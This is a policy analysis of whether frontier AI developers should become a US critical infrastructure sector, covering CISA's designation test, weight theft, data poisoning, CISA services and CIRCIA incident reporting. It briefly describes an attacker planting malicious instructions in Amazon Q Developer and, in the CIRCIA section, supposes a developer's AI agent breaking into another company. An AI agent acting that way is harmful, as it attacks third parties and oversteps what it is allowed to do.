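Treasury has a weaker claim than Commerce because its role in critical infrastructure is with banks, which mostly use AI rather than build frontier models. CyberScoop noted that both departments had become more prominent in AI policy under President Trump. The Department of Energy's knowledge of the grid would be of little use to a laboratory trying to protect its model weights, so its claim is strongest for a sector limited to data centres. The American Security Project identifies power supply as the biggest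 constraint on building data centres, but it would still keep CISA in charge and make Energy a partner.

Hayden predicts that any attempt to choose a lead agency for AI security will set off a bureaucratic turf war. He told CyberScoop that the effort to create a space sector was "as complicated as trying to find an owner", because every agency had to agree on who would be in charge. MeriTalk reported that Montgomery was still recommending an agency for space, NASA, at the April hearing.

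The recent AI bills make Hayden's prediction plausible. House leaders sent the NIST bill to the Science Committee and the American AI Security Act to the Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees, while members of the Homeland Security Committee are trying to strengthen CISA. The President could settle the matter by choosing one agency to lead a new sector or by naming two joint leads, which some existing sectors have. Joint leads might satisfy both CISA and Commerce, but AI companies could still be unsure whom to call in an emergency, as Ogles complained about data centres.

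## Does frontier AI meet the test for a sector of its own?

Frontier AI passes some parts of the government's test for a new sector more easily than others. Its developers form a recognisable industry, and existing federal arrangements do not fully deal with threats such as the theft of model weights. There is less evidence that losing a developer's service would debilitate the country, or that developers need their own councils rather than seats on the IT sector's councils. Much of the case for designation is based on the risk of theft, but that risk alone does not make something critical infrastructure under the statutory definition.

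### The test

CISA set out the test in the report that the Department of Homeland Security (2021) sent to President Biden. An appendix lists five questions to ask about a candidate sector:

1. Is it a logical collection of assets, systems or networks?
2. Does it provide a common function to the economy, government or society?
3. Could disruptions to it have debilitating effects on security, the national economy, or public health or safety?
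4. Does it face sources of risk that existing mechanisms, policies or governance structures do not fully address?
5. Do its main participants need to maintain a partnership beyond the collaboration mechanisms they already have?

Americans for Responsible Innovation combines the first two questions, leaving four conditions. If the answer to every question is yes, CISA should recommend designation. CISA would first do its own analysis and then consult other agencies and the industry. The department described this as a deliberation rather than "a fixed algorithm", and the report does not bind the President.

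### A coherent industry

OpenAI, Anthropic and their rivals all train general-purpose AI models and share the common function of supplying them to customers. Their models, weights, testing tools and delivery systems are a logical collection of assets.

The condition is harder to meet for the sector that Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes, which ranges from chip factories to chatbots. These do very different things, and the hardware arguably already falls under the IT and critical manufacturing sectors.

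But existing sectors are at least as mixed. The commercial facilities sector, for example, has seven subsectors, including real estate and lodging. The Department of Homeland Security acknowledged in 2021 that neither law nor formal federal policy defined a "sector", and that its working definition came from a 2013 planning document. Frontier AI meets that loose standard, and a sector limited to model developers would meet it more easily than one for the whole industry.

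### Would losing a developer do debilitating harm?

Supporters of designation first cite how widely AI is used. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites a 2024 Ernst & Young survey in which 64 percent of federal employees and 51 percent of state and local employees used AI applications daily or several times a week. In a 2025 survey, 51 percent of professional software developers used AI tools every day. The military used AI tools for real-time targeting in its operations in Iran, and in 2026 the Pentagon made a permanent programme of Palantir's Maven Smart System, which uses AI in command and control.

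But people can use AI heavily without depending on it. An official who consults a chatbot every day could probably manage without it for a week, though more slowly. Some of the evidence is not about frontier models. Banks have used AI to detect fraud for over a decade, and security teams were using it to scan logs in the 1990s. Americans for Responsible Innovation also cites, in a footnote, a 2025 study in which 60 percent of surveyed organisations had evaluated business-grade generative AI tools but only 5 percent had put them into production. Those figures are probably out of date, but they suggest that until recently few organisations had built essential work around these models.

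The second argument is that a handful of companies build the models that everyone else's AI products run on. The National Institute of Standards and Technology calls this an "algorithmic monoculture", in which many organisations that rely on the same model can all fail in the same way at once. The leading models also share much of their training data, so a weakness in one may exist in others.

Competition between developers reduces this danger, because a customer who loses one model can turn to another, though some uses take longer to switch. Someone who wants help with a letter can switch in minutes. A company that has built a model into its software would have to adjust its instructions for the new model, repeat its tests and check the new supplier's security. A military system that handles classified data may also need new approval. In March 2026 a Washington Post headline called Claude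 central to the US campaign in Iran, even though Anthropic was in a bitter dispute with the Pentagon. This hints that even a customer with a strong reason to switch may not be able to do so quickly.

Americans for Responsible Innovation does not discuss switching, and there appears to be no public estimate of how long essential services would take to switch developers. It is also unclear whether the remaining developers would have enough spare computing power to take on a large rival's customers.

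There are two good replies to the point about competition. The first is that CISA asks about disruption to the whole sector, and if several developers failed together, customers would have no competitor to switch to. That would take a common cause, such as a shared flaw or the failure of a cloud company that several of them use. The second is that customers only switch if they know something is wrong. If an attacker poisoned a model's training data, the model might seem to work while producing insecure software or bad advice.

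A case from July 2025 shows how far a hidden compromise could spread. An attacker put malicious instructions into the official version of Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant with 964,000 installations, and only a syntax error stopped them from running. However, the attacker tampered with a software extension rather than the underlying model, and the IT sector's 2016 plan already lists tampered products among the sector's main risks.

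On this evidence, the failure of one developer would be expensive but probably not debilitating, except perhaps for the military in the middle of an operation. The simultaneous failure of several developers might well be debilitating. CISA asks only whether disruption "could" have such effects, so frontier AI arguably meets the condition, and the case will get stronger if essential services rely on it more.

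### Data centres and developers fail differently

Americans for Responsible Innovation cites Iran's March 2026 strikes on Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates as evidence that adversaries already attack AI infrastructure. Its account of the strikes comes from a World Economic Forum article. Iranian state media described the target as "the enemy's technological infrastructure".

The group does not report which services stopped, for how long, or whether the strikes affected any frontier model. Amazon's data centres also run ordinary business software and websites. The strikes therefore show that a hostile state will attack commercial data centres during a conflict, but not that an interruption to AI would debilitate the United States. Designation would have done little to stop an attack on buildings in the Gulf.

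A developer can survive the loss of a data centre if it has copies of its weights elsewhere and can find enough chips to run them. The building's other tenants, which might include banks and hospitals, could be worse off. Most AI data centres have only short-term backup power, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation, and an attack on a specialised substation or large transformer could take a data centre offline for months.

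Data centres can also endanger the power grid. If a cluster of large ones disconnected unexpectedly, the sudden fall in demand could destabilise a region's electricity supply. That could do debilitating harm even if losing the AI services harmed nobody. This is a good reason to protect data centres, and it supports the American Security Project's narrower proposal, but it has little to do with whether AI laboratories are critical.

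A developer's models may become unavailable even if every data centre is intact. Attackers might disable the systems through which customers reach a model, or the developer might withdraw the model after finding that someone had tampered with it. Better guards and generators at data centres would not help, and the only backup would be a rival's model. Supporters of an AI sector therefore can't rely on attacks on data centres to show that developers need designation.

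### Can theft satisfy the definition?

A thief who copies a model's weights causes neither the "incapacity" nor the "destruction" that the 2001 definition requires, and the developer's customers may notice nothing. Americans for Responsible Innovation lists theft among the threats to its proposed sector but does not address this mismatch.

On an ordinary reading, theft alone does not satisfy the definition, even though a foreign state could do great damage with a stolen model. The definition counts harm to national security only when it results from an asset no longer working.

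One could argue that theft destroys the country's exclusive possession of the model, even if it leaves the model intact. That loss may be permanent, because a developer cannot undo the copying. But the definition covers "systems and assets", and a lead over a rival country is not obviously either. The same argument could also make almost any valuable trade secret critical infrastructure.

Another is to point to what the thief might do next, such as using the model to attack hospitals or the power grid. That could certainly cause incapacity, but the incapacitated systems would be the hospitals and the grid, which are already critical infrastructure.

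There is some precedent for listing things because of the danger they pose. Nuclear waste is part of a sector even though it provides no service people depend on. In 2003 the Bush administration put nuclear power plants and dams in a separate category of "key assets". The definition, as quoted by the Department of Homeland Security, covered targets whose destruction could cause large-scale death, injury or property damage, or harm national prestige, but it did not cover theft. President Obama dropped the distinction in 2013 and kept both nuclear plants and dams on the list of sectors.

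The definition is better read as determining which assets are vital, without limiting which threats the government may help with. On that reading, if losing a model would be debilitating, federal agencies can help protect it from theft as well as sabotage. The law on sector risk management agencies supports this view. It directs them to recommend measures against the "destruction, compromise, and disruption" of systems and assets, and stealing weights is a form of compromise. CISA's fourth question, about sources of risk, is also broad enough to include theft.

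So the risk of theft doesn't qualify a developer for designation, though it can be a reason to protect one that already qualifies. Supporters who want designation to help against theft must first show that disruption would be debilitating, which is the harder part of their case.

The President cannot solve this problem by rewriting the definition. *Examining Critical Infrastructure Definitions and Priorities*, an Auburn issue brief by former CISA official Bob Kolasky, explains that a president can say how agencies should interpret the definition, but only Congress can change it. Congress could add theft or compromise to the wording.

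In 2019 CISA used a broader test when it listed 55 National Critical Functions, which it defined by the effects of their "disruption, corruption, or dysfunction". That wording covers a poisoned model better than the statute does, but it still does not cover a stolen one. The Congressional Research Service notes that NSM-22 does not mention these functions.

The mismatch may matter less for individual companies. A company can belong to a sector without owning critical infrastructure, so an AI laboratory could receive help as a member of the IT sector whether or not its weights qualify.

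### Are existing frameworks inadequate?

The IT sector's plan is ten years old and covers neither AI nor the theft of a company's software. Americans for Responsible Innovation adds that developers have commercial reasons to protect their own models, but that no single company can defend itself against a foreign state or protect the whole industry. It also argues that no authority governs AI's risks the way the Federal Communications Commission governs satellite communications.

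One objection is that the government can act without creating a sector. In April 2026 the White House's science office warned of "industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American frontier models, and told agencies to work with companies on sharing information and limiting the damage. Many of the attacks that Americans for Responsible Innovation describes would also hit substations, gas compressors or internet exchange points (where networks connect), which already have lead agencies in the energy and communications sectors.

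But CISA asks only whether existing arrangements leave some risks not "fully" addressed. Americans for Responsible Innovation sets out to show something harder, that those arrangements do not "adequately" manage the sector's risks. Distillation and the theft of model weights meet CISA's test fairly easily.

A gap in the IT plan is also a reason to update that plan rather than create a new sector. In 2021 the Department of Homeland Security recommended more flexible ways of working with industries, such as construction, that support critical infrastructure without belonging to any particular sector. The government could treat AI developers similarly, at least as suppliers to other sectors.

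### Would developers gain from closer coordination?

Developers face some of the same attackers, and a method that works against one company's model may well work against a rival's, so a warning from one could help the others. Competitors might be reluctant to share these warnings without a trusted place to do it. Federal officials could also share intelligence about foreign states with all the developers at once.

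CISA's fifth question is whether the participants need a partnership beyond what they already have. This is stricter than the version in *The Invisible Backbone*, in which Americans for Responsible Innovation asks whether a sector would "meaningfully benefit" from coordination. AI developers can already apply to join the IT sector's council and its information-sharing centre, though there is little public sign that the stand-alone laboratories have done so. The laboratories may not need such a partnership, or the existing bodies may be too general to be useful to them.

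Reese, a former director for emerging technology policy at DHS, told CyberScoop that designating space as a sector would have little effect, partly because it would not bring binding cybersecurity rules. This objection is weaker for frontier AI, because CISA's question is about voluntary partnership rather than regulation. But supporters still have to identify something useful that a new council would do and the IT council could not. The best candidate is probably work on attacks against the models themselves, such as distillation and data poisoning, because most members of the IT council do not build frontier models.

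### Why space and the bioeconomy missed out

In 2021 the Department of Homeland Security raised space and the bioeconomy only as possible sectors to evaluate, though an article in The Cipher Brief (2025) claims that CISA recommended establishing a space sector.

The case for a space sector was similar to the current case for an AI sector. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission 2.0, a think tank that grew out of a commission Congress had set up, argued in 2023 that adversaries had already attacked space systems, that other sectors depended on them, and that they had unusual technical features. It also noted that much of the ground equipment was abroad. SpaceNews' *Time to designate space systems as critical infrastructure* proposed a sector running "from ground to orbit" and including sensors, data and supply chains, a scope about as wide as the one now proposed for AI.

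President Biden did not designate space or the bioeconomy as a sector in NSM-22. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, senior officials said that space was already part of so many sectors that a separate one did not make sense, and that the risks to the bioeconomy were not unique enough to justify one.

Other officials gave a similar account of space. Before NSM-22, National Cyber Director Chris Inglis said in README's *Space hacking risks pose cyber policy test for Biden admin* that the administration preferred to think about functions that cut across sectors, and so was "less likely to define a new critical sector". Valerie Moon, who worked on NSM-22 at CISA, recalled in January 2026 that space was heavily debated because its assets cut across so many of the 16 sectors.

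The stated reasons may not be the only ones. The article in The Cipher Brief blames the Federal Senior Leadership Council, a group of agencies that works by consensus, for failing to make any bold recommendation. An AI sector could face the same problem, especially if CISA and Commerce both wanted to lead it.

Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that the reasons for rejecting space and the bioeconomy do not apply to AI, because both already had regulators and lead agencies for their core functions and AI has no equivalent. But this does not address the reason officials gave for rejecting space, which was that it spanned many other sectors. AI also spans many sectors, and the group's main evidence that AI is critical is its spread through government, defence, finance, energy and IT.

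A stronger reply would be that the reason was never a good one. Electricity and communications run through every other sector, yet each belongs to a recognised sector of its own. The deciding factor is whether there is an identifiable industry to work with, and the frontier developers are a small and easily identified group. This argument might persuade a new administration, but it would also have helped the space industry, whose candidacy failed, so it doesn't set AI apart.

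The objection that the bioeconomy's risks are not unique is weaker when applied to AI. Distillation and the poisoning of training data have no close equivalent in most sectors. The theft of weights is more familiar, since foreign states have long stolen trade secrets, though few such secrets would be as useful to a thief so quickly. Dependence on a few suppliers also exists in the cloud market. But uniqueness is not one of CISA's five questions, and the Department of Homeland Security wrote in 2021 that sectors "are not distinctions of different types of risk". Officials seem to have added uniqueness as a condition for the bioeconomy, and they could do the same for AI.

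### The cloud precedent

Cloud computing may be the closest precedent for frontier AI. A few large companies dominate it, many other industries depend on it, and it already has a place in the IT sector. A CyberScoop commentary criticised NSM-22 for omitting cloud computing and space. In another CyberScoop article, a critic of the omission acknowledged that the IT sector's council did discuss the cloud, so the subject had "a home", though a less well-defined one than others had.

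Congress had earlier considered giving cloud companies priority without creating a sector for them. PubKGroup's *Critical Infrastructure Designation for Major Cloud Service Providers* describes a proposal to count them as "systemically important critical infrastructure". One obstacle was President Obama's order excluding commercial information technology from an earlier list of the most important infrastructure. A similar exclusion could also have kept a commercial AI model off that list.

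The government has left the cloud industry in the IT sector despite its importance, and could do the same with AI developers. Supporters of a separate AI sector would have to argue either that this approach has failed for cloud companies or that defending models against attacks requires separate expertise. Americans for Responsible Innovation comes closer to the second argument.

### Does the label already cover too much?

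Even a candidate that passed all five questions would join a very long list. Kolasky complains that the label is too broad to set priorities. He estimates that the current sectors contain millions of assets, including more than 300,000 water and wastewater facilities and about 100,000 schools. He also cites researchers who found that CISA's list of essential workers during the pandemic covered 71 percent of industries and about 81 percent of workers.

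Having too many sectors could also fragment the government's work, the Department of Homeland Security warned in 2021. It noted that the United States had far more sectors than the average country in a 2018 international survey. The government revised its list at least 12 times between 1996 and 2017, but the last completely new sector was critical manufacturing, added in 2008.

A sector limited to frontier developers would add only a few companies, so it would do little to dilute the critical infrastructure label. The broader version, which includes chip suppliers and data centres, would add many more. Either version would need a way to rank its members, because a laboratory whose model supports military operations matters more than one with a little-used chatbot.

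Kolasky would rather rank infrastructure by the essential functions it supports. He would start with communications, energy, transport and water, and add cloud computing and data management as a fifth. Within each, officials would look for the companies that handle the most traffic or supply and the software that many of them share. Under this system, a frontier model could become a priority without an AI sector if enough power companies or cloud providers came to rely on it. Officials would first have to find out which essential services use which models.

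## What would designation change in a developer's dealings with CISA?

Designation would require a federal agency to study the risks of the frontier AI industry, and it might give some developers higher priority for help. It would give developers access to few new services, because they can already ask CISA for most of them. Much of the planning that should follow designation is on hold, because DHS has stopped carrying out NSM-22 while the administration reviews it.

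The closest precedent is election systems, which DHS designated in 2017. Within about a year, election officials had their own councils and their own centre for sharing warnings. In 2025 CISA withdrew much of this support, although election systems were still designated.

### From designation to the national plan

The President would first name a lead agency. Under NSM-22, that agency must put an official of at least assistant secretary rank in charge of the work and must chair the council of government bodies that deal with the sector.

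No federal agency has the specific job of studying the risks to data centres or AI developers, and designation would create that job. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) overstates the gap when it claims that, because data centres lack a designation, no agency is responsible for analysing new risks to them, coordinating with the industry or leading the national response to an attack. CISA already leads the government's technical help to victims of major cyberattacks, and the FBI leads the response to the attackers. Many data centre operators are also probably in the IT sector, which DHS leads.

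The lead agency would next assess the sector's risks, in consultation with the companies' council. It would have to consider dangers from other sectors, such as power cuts, as well as attacks on the companies themselves. For AI, officials would have to decide, with little guidance from the IT sector's 2016 plan, how much the theft of model weights matters compared with sabotage or the loss of a data centre.

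The agency would then write a risk management plan based on the assessment. In the plan, the agency has to set priorities for two years, explain how it will measure success, and describe how the government and companies will share information. In every plan after the first, it also has to report progress on the previous one.

The plan could lead to regulation too, because the White House wanted it to propose any new powers the government needed to "incentivize and compel" owners to deal with the risks. A developer that took part to get free help would be contributing to a document that officials might later use to ask Congress for power over the company.

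Finally, DHS would use the assessments and plans from all the sectors to write the national risk management plan for the President. CISA's *A Plan to Protect Critical Infrastructure from 21st Century Threats* calls them "core inputs". Including AI in the national plan would make its security problems visible to the White House and the other lead agencies, but would not bring any money unless Congress provided it.

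All of this is currently on hold. DHS told the Government Accountability Office (GAO) that it had paused implementation of NSM-22 because of the review President Trump ordered in March 2025, and that no sector risk assessments could be developed until the review was over. This explanation is in the status notes, current in July 2026, to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an audit of how agencies assess AI risks. The first national plan under NSM-22 was due by April 30, 2025, and there is no public sign that DHS finished it.

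If the President designated AI during the pause, he could still name a lead agency immediately. The assessment and the plan would have to wait, unless his order set separate deadlines for them. The pause also affects the proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation, which relies on NSM-22's planning process for several of its expected benefits.

### Systemically important entities

A broad AI sector could include hundreds of companies, from chip suppliers to chatbot providers. The amount of help each developer received would depend partly on whether CISA considered it a systemically important entity.

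CISA uses the list to decide which companies should be first to receive information about risks and "other operational resources", but being listed doesn't entitle a company to any service. The intelligence agencies are supposed to keep track of their dealings with listed companies. Mussington, a CISA official, told Federal News Network that the aim was to make sure that the government knew who these companies were and that they were "properly supported".

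The list could also bring burdens, because NSM-22 directs regulators to consider it, where appropriate, when they apply risk management requirements. This would matter little to an AI developer today, since no federal agency sets general security rules for frontier AI. If Congress gave an agency that power, the agency could use the list to decide which developers to regulate first.

CISA's list replaced an earlier one. President Obama told DHS in section 9 of Executive Order 13636 (February 2013) to identify each year the critical infrastructure where a cyber incident could have "catastrophic regional or national effects" (DHS, *Support to Critical Infrastructure at Greatest Risk (“Section 9 Report”) Summary*, 2018). DHS had to notify the owners confidentially and let them ask it to reconsider. In 2017 President Trump ordered a review of how the government could support these companies' cybersecurity.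 DHS then worked with defence, intelligence and law enforcement officials to identify the powers and services available.

In recommendations published by CISA (2023), some of the agency's outside advisers stressed the shortcomings of the section 9 process and urged CISA to replace it with its new work on systemically important entities. President Biden made that change in NSM-22, under which the new list also satisfies the 2013 requirement.

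AI developers fit the new test better than the old one. President Obama's order kept commercial IT products off the section 9 list, but NSM-22's description of systemically important entities has no such exclusion. The description also covers malfunction from any cause, so a model that gave dangerous advice to thousands of companies after an attacker poisoned its training data might count. Theft fits the description as poorly as it fits the 2001 definition.

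But a company has to control critical infrastructure to be a systemically important entity, so belonging to the IT sector is not enough. CISA would have to conclude that the developer's models or computer systems met the 2001 definition. Designating AI would make this conclusion easier to defend, though CISA could reach it without a new sector.

CISA has been slow to draw up the list. In 2023 its director, Jen Easterly, planned to identify the first entities by the end of September, according to Federal News Network's *CISA establishing ‘systemically important entities’ office*. The analysis was still under way after President Biden issued NSM-22 in April 2024. The Congressional Research Service noted that NSM-22 set no deadline for the list. It is unclear whether the current pause affects this work, since the 2013 order requires an annual list regardless.

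Members of Congress tried in 2022 to make this secretive process more predictable for companies. An amendment published by the House Rules Committee, which Congress did not enact, would have required DHS to notify each company within 30 days and explain its decision. It would also have capped the number of companies at 200, though DHS could have raised the cap after four years.

### Services a developer can already request

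Federal law lets CISA give technical assistance, risk management support and incident response to "non-Federal entities" that ask for them, whether or not they are in a designated sector. The law also lets CISA decide whom to help, so designation would not entitle a developer to this help.

CISA aims many of its free services at critical infrastructure organisations. Most frontier developers should be able to use them, because they can describe themselves as members of the IT sector.

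| Service | What CISA does | Would an AI developer need a new designation? |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability scanning | Checks systems connected to the internet for known weaknesses | No, it can ask as an IT company |
| Security assessments | Tests or reviews a company's networks, or inspects the physical security of a site | No, but specialists' time is limited, so priority could matter |
| Exercises | Provides materials for practising the response to an attack, and sometimes helps run the exercise | No, and many of the materials are public |
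| Incident response | Helps a victim find an intruder, limit the damage and recover | No, it can ask during an attack |
| Security advisers | Sends regional staff to advise on cyber and physical security | No, it can contact the regional office |
| Network monitoring | Watches for intruders through a voluntary programme called CyberSentry | Designation alone would not be enough, because the programme is for operators of industrial control systems that support critical functions |

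CISA also funds the public catalogue of known software flaws that security teams around the world use, and anyone can consult it.

Developers can generally get CISA's services by asking for them. The clearest exception is CyberSentry, which protects the computers that run physical equipment, such as pumps and turbines. A data centre operator might have a case for joining because of its power and cooling systems, but a developer that rents its computing power probably would not. Making AI a critical infrastructure sector would not change the programme's purpose.

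The services also differ in how useful they would be to a frontier developer. Vulnerability scanning can find a server that someone forgot to update, but not an employee copying model weights, and a large developer probably has security staff who can do this scanning. Incident response might be more valuable, since CISA can compare an attack on one company with attacks it has seen elsewhere.

A small AI laboratory could gain more from the basic services than OpenAI or Google would. But large companies are the most likely to get priority as systemically important entities, and they need those services least. For them, the main attraction is probably intelligence about foreign attackers.

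Matt Hayden, the former DHS official, told CyberScoop that designation puts an industry in a special category in the government's eyes. That status may decide which company gets help when two want the same team of specialists in the same week. But the size of the benefit is hard to judge, because there appear to be no public figures on how long companies wait for CISA's help or how often it turns down companies outside the recognised sectors.

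### Does designation open a federal monitoring programme?

CyberScoop also lists access to Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation (CDM) among the benefits of designation. This appears to be a mistake.

CISA's Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation (CDM) programme gives civilian federal agencies tools that show what is connected to their networks, who has access and which systems need repair. Summaries go to a central dashboard, so CISA can see weaknesses across the government. State and local governments can buy some of the same products through federal purchasing arrangements, but doing so does not enrol them in the programme.

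Designating an industry does not make its private companies eligible for CDM. Banks, hospitals and water companies are already in designated sectors, and they do not qualify. An AI developer could buy similar tools from the companies that supply them to the government. It might also encounter CDM as a supplier if a federal agency ran its products on a network that CDM monitors.

### The election systems precedent

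DHS Secretary Jeh Johnson designated election systems on January 6, 2017, two weeks before he left office. He made them a subsector of the government facilities sector. The subsector covers polling places, voter registration databases, voting machines and the systems that count and report votes. PPD-21, the directive then in force, let the Secretary approve such changes after consulting the President's homeland security adviser.

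The decision followed Russian attempts to interfere in the 2016 election. Johnson said designation would make election systems a priority for federal help, but only for officials who asked for it. He also said it would not mean federal regulation or takeover of elections.

Many state officials were unconvinced. States and localities run American elections, and officials feared that designation would let the federal government interfere. Brian Kemp, then Georgia's secretary of state and one of the most prominent critics, called it federal overreach. In February 2017 the National Association of Secretaries of State, whose members include most states' chief election officials, passed a resolution opposing the designation.

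Some officials also doubted that they needed designation, since DHS was already offering them free services without it. According to Johnson, 33 states and 36 cities and counties had used DHS's cybersecurity help by election day in November 2016.

But designation did lead to new organisations. Federal, state and local officials set up a government council in October 2017. Voting machine makers and other companies formed an industry council in early 2018. The non-profit Center for Internet Security used federal funding to open a centre where election offices could exchange warnings. By the November 2018 elections, all 50 states and more than 1,000 local offices had joined it. CISA, which took over DHS's election work that month, later appointed advisers who specialised in elections.

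Designation was only one reason for this growth. In September 2017 DHS told 21 states that Russian hackers had targeted them before the 2016 election, which must have made its offers of help more attractive. Congress also gave the states $380 million for election security in March 2018 and $425 million in December 2019 under the Help America Vote Act of 2002, which did not require designation. Designation may have strengthened the political case for these grants, but it is hard to tell how much.

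In February 2025 CISA put staff who worked on election security on leave, began a review of that work and stopped funding the election centre. The next month it cut about $10 million from its yearly funding for the Center for Internet Security. The administration's budget request for fiscal 2026 would have ended the election security programme. Election offices could still ask for general services such as scanning, but state officials reported weaker support from CISA's regional offices and advisers in September 2025, according to media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service.

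By February 2025, many of the officials who had opposed designating election infrastructure had come to value CISA's help. That month, the National Association of Secretaries of State asked DHS Secretary Kristi Noem to keep the agency's election services. The designation was still in place when the Congressional Research Service described the subsector in March 2026.

The officials' original fears had some basis, however. In March 2025 President Trump ordered DHS to review the security of electronic voting and registration systems for as long as the designation lasted. The order fell short of a takeover, but the President used the designation to justify a review that state officials had not requested.

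### What the precedent means for AI companies

The history of the election subsector suggests that designation can lead to new organisations fairly quickly when officials want them and someone funds them. The government council took nine months to form, and the warning centre took a little over a year to open. An AI sector might take about as long. It could be faster because there are few frontier developers, or slower if agencies argued over who was in charge.

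The events of 2025 suggest that designation does not guarantee developers lasting support. CISA could withdraw staff and funding even if the President and Congress left the designation in place. AI companies could reduce this risk by funding their own warning centre, which large developers could easily afford, unlike most county election offices.

The comparison with election offices is weaker on whether AI companies would use CISA's services. Thousands of election offices are small and have little or no security staff, so a free scan can be very useful to them. Frontier developers are rich companies that employ security specialists. They also compete with one another and might hesitate to show a federal agency their weaknesses or trade secrets. State officials mainly worried about control over elections, so their eventual acceptance of CISA is weak evidence that AI companies would get over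 these concerns.

The election precedent also can't show that designation makes anyone safer. CISA can count the offices that joined the centre or used its scanning service, but it is much harder to know how many attacks would otherwise have succeeded. There was no comparable group of offices without the designation, and states were spending more on security at the same time.

### Could CISA deliver?

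CISA's staff shortage would limit what it could offer a new sector, especially since many senior leaders left in 2025. Noem said in May 2025 that she wanted to put CISA "back on mission", focused on critical infrastructure and national defence. But the administration's 2026 budget request would have cut the agency's budget by nearly $500 million.

Some of the cuts affected services that an AI developer might use. CISA's funding for the public catalogue of software flaws almost ended in April 2025, before industry and government partners persuaded it to renew the contract, according to media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service. In its 2026 budget request, CISA also proposed phasing out all its chemical security inspectors, who had continued to help plants voluntarily after Congress let the mandatory chemical programme lapse. This suggests that voluntary services are easy to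 cut, even in a designated sector.

A sector of a few frontier developers would not need many CISA staff, but they would have to understand how attackers steal model weights or poison training data. AI companies can pay people with that expertise far more than the government can, so recruiting them would be harder than restoring CISA's regional offices.

The government's earlier attempt to assess AI risks does not inspire much confidence. In October 2023 President Biden gave the lead agencies 90 days to assess how the use of AI could endanger their sectors. GAO compared the 17 resulting assessments, which covered the 16 sectors and one subsector, with six basic steps of risk assessment and found that none fully covered all six.

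All 17 of the agencies' assessments identified uses of AI, and 16 proposed ways to reduce the risks. But only one estimated how likely any of the risks were, and none measured the level of risk, which depends on both the likelihood of an event and the harm it would do. Seven partly matched their proposed protections to particular risks, and the other ten did not.

Agency officials blamed the short deadline, the speed at which AI was changing and the lack of past data. DHS's template also omitted the likelihood of each danger and the overall level of risk, and a revised version in August 2024 still left gaps. The expected date for fixing the guidance has slipped from March 2025 to March 2027.

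These assessments covered the use of AI by hospitals, power companies and others, rather than threats to AI developers. But an assessment of an AI sector would face the same difficulties, and they might be worse, because little public data exists on attempts to steal model weights and frontier models can change greatly in the two years between assessments. Officials could get better information from the developers if the developers trusted them with it.

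CISA has had trouble supporting the existing sectors as well. In GAO's 2023 review of the lead agencies, officials for 11 of the 16 sectors said that CISA could improve its support, according to HSToday. GAO found that CISA was updating its guidance but had set no timetable for finishing. For the communications sector, which DHS leads through CISA and which has much in common with IT, GAO recommended that CISA assess whether its help was effective and revise the sector's plan.

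Senator Warner's bill on updating the sector plans could force a decision, but it has made little visible progress. Quiver Quantitative's *S. 4728* (2026), which appears to be the record of that bill, lists only its introduction and referral to a committee in June 2026.

The quality of support also varies by sector. Kolasky, the former CISA official, told CyberScoop that the 16 sectors are "all over the place in terms of how they're functioning". The Congressional Research Service similarly found that some partnerships between government and industry have attracted little interest, while others seem to have helped build active communities.

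Given Kolasky's warning, it is risky to predict an AI sector's benefits from the most successful examples. Developers could get regular access to experts who know their business, or they could get what the IT sector has now, an official contact and an out-of-date plan. The outcome would depend partly on which agency led the sector and how much money and staff came with that role.

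## Would developers have to report incidents under CIRCIA?

A large AI laboratory would probably have to report serious cyber incidents to CISA under CIRCIA, the 2022 reporting law, once CISA's final rule takes effect. As of early December 2026, there was no sign that CISA had published that rule. Designation would barely change which laboratories must report, because the rule CISA proposed in April 2024 would already cover the large ones. A separate AI sector might even make it less clear whether they are covered.

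The proposed rule would cover the theft of model weights and an attack that takes a model offline. It probably would not cover distillation, in which a rival trains a model on the answers of a developer's model. If a developer's AI agent broke into another company, the victim might have to report the breach, but the developer might not.

### What the law requires

CIRCIA requires three main kinds of report. The deadlines below come from CISA's 2024 proposed rule, *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements*.

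| Report | When a company must file it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Covered cyber incident | It reasonably believes that a serious cyber incident has occurred | 72 hours after forming that belief |
| Ransom payment | It pays a ransom after a ransomware attack, or someone pays on its behalf | 24 hours after the payment |
| Supplemental report | It learns something substantially new or different, or pays a ransom after its first report | Promptly, or within 24 hours for a payment |

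A company would have to report a ransom payment even if the attack itself was too minor to report. After reporting an incident, it would have to keep sending updates until it told CISA that the incident was over and fully resolved.

The 72-hour deadline starts when a company reasonably believes an incident has occurred, even if it has not confirmed one, because CISA hopes to warn other likely victims quickly. This standard could be difficult for an AI laboratory to apply, since an unusual transfer of data might be a theft or an engineer's experiment.

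In its report, a laboratory would have to describe the affected systems and their locations, its security measures, the weaknesses that the attacker exploited and the attacker's methods. It would also have to provide samples of any malicious software it had found and identify any suspected attackers. It would have to state whether the affected systems support the intelligence agencies or hold classified information, which could apply to laboratories with national security contracts. Companies only have to provide the information they have.

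If CISA suspects that a covered company has failed to report, it can ask the company for information. If it gets no adequate answer within 72 hours, CIRCIA lets it issue a subpoena, which the Attorney General can ask a court to enforce. The law sets no fine for missing a deadline, but a court could hold a company in contempt for defying the subpoena. Under the proposed rule, CISA could also refer a company to the officials who decide whether to bar contractors from federal work, which would be a serious threat to a laboratory with large government contracts.

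Congress also gave legal protections to companies that file reports. Reports are exempt from disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act, and filing one does not waive legal privilege or trade secret protection. Nobody can sue a company just for filing a report or use the report as evidence in court. Regulators generally cannot take action against a company based on information they learned only from its report.

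These protections cover only the report, so customers could still sue a laboratory over the breach itself, and a regulator could still act on facts it learned elsewhere. A company that waits for a subpoena has less protection, because CISA can give prosecutors and regulators the information it obtains by subpoena.

For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*. Laboratories can report voluntarily, and a separate federal programme can protect the information they submit from disclosure.

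### Which companies would the proposed rule cover?

A company would have to report incidents if it was in one of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors and either was large enough or met one of the criteria for particular industries.

The Small Business Administration sets the size limit for each industry based on annual revenue or number of employees. A company over the limit for its industry would have to report even if it owned no critical infrastructure.

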